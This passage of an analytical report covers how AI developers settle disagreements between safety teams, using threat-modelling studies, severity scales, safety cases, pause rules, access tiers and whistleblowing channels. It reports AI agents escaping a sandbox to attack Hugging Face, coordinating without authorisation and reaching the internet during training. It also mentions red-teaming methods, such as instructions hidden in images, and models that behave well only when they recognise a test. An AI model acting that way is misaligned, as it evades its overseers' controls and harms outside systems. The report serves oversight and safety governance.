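| A 24-hour trial in which outside researchers looked for flaws | Found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server |

These are real improvements, but the study had no comparison group. Monitoring software would probably have detected intrusion attempts on many groups of unwatched machines, so the 541 attempts aren't evidence that threat modelling chose these machines better than another method would have. Some of the measures were standard advice. Stevens and colleagues consider this a finding, because the organisation had not adopted them despite complying with the applicable standards. The volunteers may also have been keener than their colleagues.

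The individual sessions exposed some hidden premises. Four participants realised that the organisation relied too heavily on personal relationships, which could disappear if staff or politicians changed. Two of them recommended backing these relationships with formal agreements. Participants also chose different critical assets depending on their jobs. Of 18 technicians, 16 chose a digital tool such as a firewall, while four of six people in supporting roles chose relationships, funding or policies. Separate sessions made this difference visible, whereas a single meeting might have produced one list dominated by the technicians.

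### Assumptions as reasons to stop looking

People often use assumptions to shorten the work. Van Landuyt and Joosen collected 640 assumptions from 96 people, 91 of them master's students and five of them experts, who applied STRIDE to the same online service for producing invoices and payslips. They worked on paper, in a single session of two and a half hours. The two researchers classified each assumption by its effect on the analysis:

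| | Students (602 assumptions) | Experts (38 assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded a threat | 58% | 74% |
| Explained why a threat was relevant | 24% | 18% |
| Changed a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Had no clear effect | 2% | 5% |

Most assumptions served to rule out threats. A typical example was that encryption keys "are stored safely", which excludes every attack that begins with a stolen key. If that turns out to be wrong, someone has to reconsider all those attacks. But about 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' stated only the condition, not its effect on the threats, so a colleague who later learned that the keys were exposed would have to work out which attacks the analyst had dismissed. The register's column for dependent safeguards is meant to prevent this.

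Only about 9% of the assumptions referred to an attacker, even indirectly, which gives some support for also using personas. The time limit may have encouraged people to exclude threats, and five experts are too few for a reliable comparison with students. Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 6.5% of the students' assumptions to be implausible, which is reassuring about this group, but everyone knew the system well. A premise about how a new AI model will behave is much harder to check by reading it.

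Tuma and colleagues saw assumptions play the same role in industry. They studied 15 participants at two automotive companies, apparently including two students who only observed. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that identifies the most important assets and then concentrates on threats to them. The eSTRIDE teams could also skip threats that an existing protection would stop. For example, if they assumed a connection was encrypted and both ends had proved their identity, they didn't need to consider an impostor on it.

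The teams found correct threats at about the same rate with both methods, but the eSTRIDE teams found more high-priority ones, 8 against 4 at the first company and 15 against 6 at the second. Each company had only one team per method, so differences between the people could explain some of the gap.

The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it was consistent with the team's own assumptions. This is a fair way to judge how well a team followed the method. But a team that wrongly assumed a connection was secure would lose no marks for the attacks it had ignored, and two teams with contradictory assumptions could both score well.

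### Red teaming an AI product

Red-teamers can expose a false assumption that nobody has written down. They need a product to attack, an attacker to imitate and a definition of failure. They try to cause that failure, then report what worked. To identify the assumption, someone still has to ask why the developers thought the attack wouldn't work.

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's experience and presents a framework for recording the system, the person the tester is imitating, the methods used, the weakness and the impact. This person can be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so the framework can cover both misuse and accidents. One case study looked at how a chatbot responded to a user in distress.

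In another case, a model that accepted both text and images was much easier to manipulate when the testers put their malicious instructions inside an image. Anyone who built a safeguard that checked only typed text would have been assuming that harmful instructions arrive as text. The team also found a conventional security flaw in an AI application for processing video, caused by an outdated software component. A tester who thought AI red teaming meant only talking to a model would have missed it. Microsoft chose to publish these cases, so they show what red teaming can find, but not how often it exposes a mistaken assumption.

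*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should prioritise clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles, and should focus on what real attackers might do. It also calls for tests of the whole system, including a company's ability to detect and ban malicious users. Testing against a specification makes the product team state what it considers a failure, which can reveal disagreements before launch.

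However, the specification can be wrong. Testers using Meta's internal chatbot rules in early 2025 would have marked romantic conversations with children as acceptable, because the rules allowed them. A red team that reports only breaches of the specification can't correct it, so testers also need a way to report behaviour that is permitted but seems harmful.

### STPA and Delphi in AI

A few researchers have begun to apply the other methods to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a scenario from an earlier paper on AI control, the use of safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned. It lists unsafe control actions and traces how some could occur. The analysis suggests that STPA can identify causes that a less structured approach may miss. Because it used a published scenario, it doesn't show whether teams in a company would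 find the same causes or act on them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated how better scores on hacking benchmarks would affect each stage of an attack. Breaking an attack into stages can show where two experts differ, for example over the number of attackers or their chance of success. But the purpose was to estimate the risk from outside attackers, not to compare the assumptions of teams within one company.

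### Did any study measure agreement?

Most of the field studies and experiments on threat modelling described here counted threats, and none measured success by agreement between teams. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many valid threats 57 students found per hour and how accurate the results were. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) measured productivity and precision (the share of reported threats that were correct). A related paper, *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), says earlier studies either were inconclusive on some measures of performance or focused on performance and ignored human factors.

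The automotive study comes closest, because Tuma and colleagues report how many correct threats the two teams at each company had in common. At the first company, one team found 12 and the other 13, with six in common. That makes 19 different threats, an overlap of about 32%. At the second, the teams found 40 and 32, with 14 in common, an overlap of about 24%. The two teams at each company had similar expertise and analysed the same system, yet most of the threats on their combined list came from only one team.

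At the first company, the overlap was greater for high-priority threats. The eSTRIDE team found all four that the STRIDE team did. At the second company, the teams found 17 different high-priority threats and shared only four. Because the teams used different methods, these figures don't show how much two teams would differ if they used the same one. A small overlap also doesn't prove that the teams disagreed, since a team may not have thought of a threat that it would have accepted at once.

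A company could measure agreement more directly by asking two teams to judge the same list of premises separately. Suppose they each mark 16 of 20 premises as true and give the same answer on 16. That is 80% agreement, but two teams that answered at random in the same proportions would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

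A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Repeating the exercise after a workshop would show whether the teams agreed more, though they could have moved towards the same mistake. The four premises on which the teams gave different answers would be more useful to safeguard designers than the score.

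## Methods for settling on one set of safeguards

Even after two teams identify the premises they disagree about, somebody has to decide what to build. Gathering more evidence can take months, and a launch or a running experiment may require a decision sooner. A company can decide using a shared severity scale, a safety case, a cross-team board, or a default action, or it can adopt different safeguards for different users and stages of development. Some staff will usually still disagree, so the company also needs a way to hear their objections.

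### A shared severity scale

A severity scale ranks events or capabilities by seriousness and assigns a response to each rank. Teams can then agree on the response without agreeing on the cause. For example, if the security and alignment teams have both accepted that any unapproved transfer of an access token ends a coding agent's session, they can end the session immediately and debate the cause later.

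OpenAI planned a scale like this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and was still developing it when it published its report in August 2026. In the report, OpenAI observed that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. The scale's triggers for escalation would include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. Staff who found isolated agents using a message board, for example, would have to escalate this even if they thought it harmless.

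OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so it needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so it needs adequate safeguards during development as well. Staff test each model to see whether it has reached either level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, approves the threat models on which the levels are based.

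A scale can't settle a dispute about a threat it doesn't cover. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards did not yet, so OpenAI kept both as research topics. It handled persuasion outside the framework. An alignment researcher who suspects that a model hides its behaviour will struggle to show that the risk is measurable.

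People can also set the thresholds badly. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, which looked mainly at Anthropic's first safety framework, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that the framework lacked rigorous reasons for its numerical thresholds and that developers needed to be accountable for rating a dangerous model too low. Staff who assess one model at a time could also miss a catastrophe that several models might cause together.

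Staff at the same company may be using two different severity scales. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Two people could therefore disagree about an event's severity only because they consulted different documents. The problem is larger between companies. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI has proposed common severity levels for incident reports.

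### Threats that published policies cover

Frontier safety policies are companies' published rules for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them as they stood in December 2025. Counting the threats in its summary gives the following picture:

| Threat | Policies that name it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 (all but Cohere's) |
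| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 (all but Naver's) |
| Automated AI research | 6 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI) |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 (Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI) |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 (Google DeepMind, NVIDIA) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (Cohere, NVIDIA) |

The count for loss of control depends on whether it includes two similar risks, autonomous replication in Magic's list and advanced autonomy in Microsoft's. None of the twelve lists users' emotional dependence on a chatbot or ordinary mistakes by agents, although Cohere's entry for insecure code comes close to covering such mistakes.

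These omissions make some sense in documents about catastrophe, but they leave anyone worried about flattery, as OpenAI's testers were in April 2025, without a written threshold to cite. Companies also revise the policies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

### Safety cases with explicit assumptions

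A safety case puts the teams' premises into one argument. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use and breaks that claim into smaller ones, each with evidence and assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for a developer to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

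An illustrative case for the claim that the coding agent is unlikely to leak customers' tokens might include these parts:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Team that answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens can go only to approved addresses | Tests of the sandbox | No approved site passes data on | Security |
| Reviewers will notice an agent that tries to leak tokens | Replays of past incidents | The logs are complete | Alignment |
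| Thieves seldom control a customer's account | Login records | Customers report stolen logins | Misuse prevention |

A reviewer can now ask what would happen if customers don't report stolen logins. The layout also makes it easier to see how uncertainty adds up. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions and the teams are 90% confident in each, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Each team might be satisfied with its own part even though the whole case is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

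In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well as for release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

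*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a process in which several senior managers would review each case, including a research head or vice-president, the safety lead and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would be held accountable for the case and any incident response in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to take safety seriously, but it could also tempt them to write a reassuring case or play down an incident.

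Some of the guidelines concern the quality of the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. Without this check, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce misleading evidence for the case. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment inside or outside the company.

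The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may select evidence that favours it. Outside assessors can partly correct for this. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four of them on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company testing four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
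- strong tests do not get them to do so;
- they have not tried to during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

If Apollo finds that one of these claims is false, OpenAI will know which part of its argument to reconsider. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slowed releases. Better evidence that the procedure works would be a run that a reviewer stopped or changed because of a weak assumption.

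### Boards and decision rights

A cross-team board can hear every team's evidence and choose between them, but many boards only advise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (2024) that the committee would have authority to delay a launch over safety concerns.

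The advisory group can therefore settle a technical disagreement between teams, but it can't overrule an executive. The committee may be able to, if it hears about the problem in time. Its members depend on other people's summaries, as NASA's reviewers depended on briefings from the booster engineers. The November post leaves some discretion over what reaches either body, since OpenAI writes that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

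One method is to assign decision rights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to clarify who could pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, notify affected parties and approve restoration. The incident report did not name who would hold these rights.

It can make sense to let more people pause a run than restart it. For example, any on-call engineer might be allowed to pause a run, while restarting it would require approval from both security and alignment staff. In July, OpenAI restarted its evaluations after fixing one software flaw. If alignment staff had needed to approve the restart, they could have asked why the agents were communicating, though they might still have approved it.

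Anthropic hopes that the published deadlines in its Frontier Safety Roadmap will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments to coordinate. The unredacted version is available to full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors. The roadmap is only one part of Anthropic's governance, and a missed deadline doesn't automatically stop a launch.

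The update log records some of Anthropic's choices between competing work. In May 2026, it postponed a study of extreme security measures by four and a half months so that the same staff could work on broader security improvements. It also completed an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards, then decided against setting a public goal with a target date because the work was already advancing through other internal processes. In October, it retired its main alignment goal while it considered a replacement. One review under that goal, covering training data and rewards, had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

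For another goal, Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system, which matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons with its bug bounties for biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but the result is still good evidence that it can find flaws faster. It is much weaker evidence that the company makes good decisions about the flaws it finds.

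In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies made a joint commitment with the US president to a similar set of roles, summarised in National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside assessor and an independent committee of directors. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and leaves open what the assessors must test.

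### Can a board stop a launch?

A common objection is that none of these bodies has much power to override a deadline. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, resigned in autumn 2026 and described a culture of "perpetual sprints". He thinks releasing systems and learning from the problems "guarantees periodic failures". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, where layers of safeguards keep one person's error from causing a disaster. When the two employees warned about monitoring, executives reportedly answered that testing had to keep to the release schedule, which also supports the objection.

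OpenAI has since accepted several delays. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to deploy and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It said it wanted time to bring monitoring, alignment and security up to its standards. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that until training runs met the new requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today. The company also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra.

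These delays show that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes give up speed. But the delays came after a serious public incident, when carrying on would also have been damaging, and the company's statements don't establish that a board forced any of them. A stronger test would be a delay that the advisory group or committee imposed before anything went wrong, against the wishes of the executives responsible for the launch.

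Written stopping conditions can help because staff don't have to invent a reason to stop during a dispute, though someone still has to decide whether the conditions apply. In METR's comparison of twelve policies, nine included conditions for stopping deployment and eight included conditions for stopping development.

No internal board can stop a competitor, either. In November 2026, OpenAI argued for industry-wide limits on more powerful systems and cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports the company's argument that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors. Every company has an interest in saying this, but a safety committee can't remove the disadvantage of pausing alone by making a better decision.

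### Pausing when staff can't rule out danger

A default action applies when nobody has settled the facts in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a current example. Monitoring software examines a model's activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a concern appears. For the most serious alerts, such as a possible breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false positive.

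Staff don't have to agree on whether an alert comes from a hacker, a misaligned agent or a broken test. If the security engineer thinks it is serious and the researcher thinks it is probably noise, the run stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. This reverses the burden of proof before the *Challenger* launch, when engineers had to show that the flight was unsafe.

Suppose a company gets 1,000 such alerts a year, of which five are real. Its staff can clear 90% of the false alarms within 30 minutes and never clear a real one by mistake. If they pause whenever an alert isn't cleared in that time, they will make about 100 needless pauses and stop all five real incidents. If they paused only after proving danger, they might stop only two. Pausing by default is therefore worthwhile if a missed incident is more than about 33 times as bad as a needless pause.

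According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, after deciding that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The article reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

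The rule can fail if the monitor misses something, if staff wrongly clear an alert, or if nobody responds to one. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically when staff didn't respond. Its September guidelines recommended an automatic pause in that case. Alerting staff and waiting for their decision could also take an hour in total, which may be too long for a fast attack.

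When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, already knowing what to look for, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Staff would have had plenty of time to apply the rule before the breach.

On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection worked well even though the isolation meant to prevent the problem had failed. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. One case is too few to estimate how often the monitor would succeed, but it is stronger evidence than the replay because nobody had chosen it as a test.

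By November, OpenAI had also built a central control that it says can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the control is part of the system that runs the models, researchers don't each have to build their own off switch. The control makes pausing faster, but someone still has to order the pause unless it is automatic.

A company can also use a default in its planning. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was preparing as though its new models could pose a High risk. Preparing this way avoids a long argument over whether a model has just crossed a threshold. However, the company may put strict safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, and it needs a rule for when to relax them.

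### Different safeguards for different users

If two teams are each right about different users, the company can offer two access tiers, with strict safeguards for general users and fewer restrictions for people it has vetted. Claude Fable 5.1 (for general users) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (for vetted users) are a current example. Anthropic also says its protections against chemical and biological weapons include classifier exemptions for trusted users. OpenAI has loosened the restrictions on GPT-5.6-cyber for trusted cybersecurity researchers.

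Tiers settle the argument over which single cut-off should apply to everybody. The argument then moves to vetting, where staff judge an applicant's identity, employer and purpose. Suppose 2,000 people apply for the less restricted tier, 20 of them malicious, and the company wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants. Both teams accept the tier as long as fewer than one approved user in 1,000 is malicious:

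| Malicious applicants that vetting catches | Approved users | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 (90%) | 1,784 | About 1 in 890 |
| 19 of 20 (95%) | 1,783 | About 1 in 1,780 |

The tier is too risky in the first row and acceptable in the second, even though the rows differ by only one applicant. The company usually won't know which applicants were malicious, so two teams could argue about the catch rate for as long as they argued about the classifier.

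Vetting can also fail after a user is approved. A thief who steals an approved account gets the less restricted model, so the tier increases the damage from a stolen login. An approved user might also change jobs or sell access. The company can respond with stronger login checks, limits on what each customer may do and regular renewal of approval.

A trustworthy user does not make the model trustworthy. An honest security tester could give an agent a legitimate hacking task, and the agent could still attack a system outside the agreed scope. Removing a misuse classifier for that tester is reasonable only if other safeguards, such as limits on network access, still work. The alignment team therefore needs a say in the access tier for vetted users, even if the misuse-prevention team is satisfied with the vetting.

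### Different safeguards at different stages

A company can also change its safeguards as it learns more about a model. OpenAI's November 2026 process has three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Safeguards OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it in sandboxes | Isolation without live internet access, and monitoring |
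| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Alignment, limits built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment and limits built into the surrounding system |

OpenAI partly settles a disagreement about how far to trust the model by expanding its access in stages. During research, OpenAI makes the more pessimistic assumption that alignment may fail. It relies on alignment more as the model gains access to the internet, internal messages and code. The evidence for each expansion comes from alignment tests, monitoring and attempts to break the sandbox, including attempts by OpenAI's own strongest models.

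Staged safeguards are weakest when a model moves from one stage to the next. A model that behaves well in a sandbox has had few chances to misuse employees' messages, so reviewers have to predict its behaviour under conditions the tests may not reproduce. A company could reduce this risk by widening the model's access gradually. Stages also help only if each stage's main safeguard works, and the September breach happened in the research stage, where OpenAI relied most on isolation.

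### Central and embedded safety teams

All these methods need people who understand the risks. Companies can put these people in a central team that serves the whole company or embed them in the groups that build models and products. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, alongside teams for safety and alignment research. Its platform safety teams watched for misuse in its products and passed what they learned to the other teams.

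OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cites the Financial Times and reports that senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining before selling shares to the public. Altman had also told staff to focus on ChatGPT and cut back on "side quests".

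An embedded cyber specialist can see a design while it is still easy to change, and may know more about what researchers actually do than someone who only reads their reports. But a central team is better placed to compare risks across the company, keep to one severity scale, and object without having to oppose its own manager.

Separate specialists struggle most with risks that cross categories. In July, the agents carried out a cyberattack, coordinated in unexpected ways and kept trying to complete impossible tasks. OpenAI concluded in its report that responding to such behaviour can require expertise from alignment, safety, security and training staff. The Safety Advisory Group could bring these staff together, but somebody still has to notice the problem and prepare the evidence.

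OpenAI's stated reason for the change concerns efficiency, which isn't evidence that embedded specialists find more risks. The timing isn't strong evidence of indifference to safety either, since the company was adding monitoring and security measures in the same period. A useful comparison would track how many serious problems staff found, how quickly they raised them and how often managers acted, both before and after the change. A company could combine the two designs by placing specialists in product groups while a central safety team sets their pay and promotion. This would avoid the arrangement at NASA, whose safety offices got their money from the work they were supposed to check.

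### Minority warnings

Seeking consensus in boards and reviews can hide a warning. A member who sees something the others have missed may give in, or the summary for executives may leave out the objection. The voting rule also affects whether a warning gets through.

Suppose three reviewers independently judge a training run. Each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound run.

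| Rule | Flawed runs stopped | Sound runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must object | 50% | About 0.7% |
| Any one reviewer can veto | 87.5% | About 14% |

The veto in OpenAI's September guidelines therefore gives a lone objector much more power, but it also causes more needless delays. It helps little if the reviewers share a mistaken premise, and it doesn't help staff who aren't reviewers. Those staff need a way to send the board a signed objection, with their reasons unaltered, and get a written answer. A company that considers this too slow could limit it to decisions that are hard to reverse.

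### The October dismissals

People use such channels only if they expect to keep their jobs. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

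The researchers disputed this in an open letter on 8 October. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied leaking to the press. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers worried former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Balesni claimed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

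OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

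Wang wrote that OpenAI had told her the reason for her firing was her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting and had later asked the IT department to remove it. She also said she had opened a confidential message by accident and told the executive soon afterwards. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, summarising TechCrunch, reports that the company didn't directly answer questions about which policies the three researchers had broken.

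Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have a good reason that it can't share without exposing private information, but its silence keeps anyone from checking. The researchers' account is more detailed, though they too have a stake in the outcome. Neither side has published records of what they shared, with whom, or who approved it.

The dispute may also reflect two threat models. A security team that fears insider leaks will see an employee who shares confidential findings as a danger, while an alignment researcher may see outside experts as a safeguard against the company's mistakes. Both can be right, so a company needs to say in advance what staff may share, with which organisations and with whose approval. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind.

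OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations to work with outside assessors, keep advanced models monitorable and support open discussion. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is weak evidence that it did. It would be more convincing if OpenAI set clear rules and staff later objected without harm to their careers.

The November agreements with outside assessors offer another channel, with limits. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short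 of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
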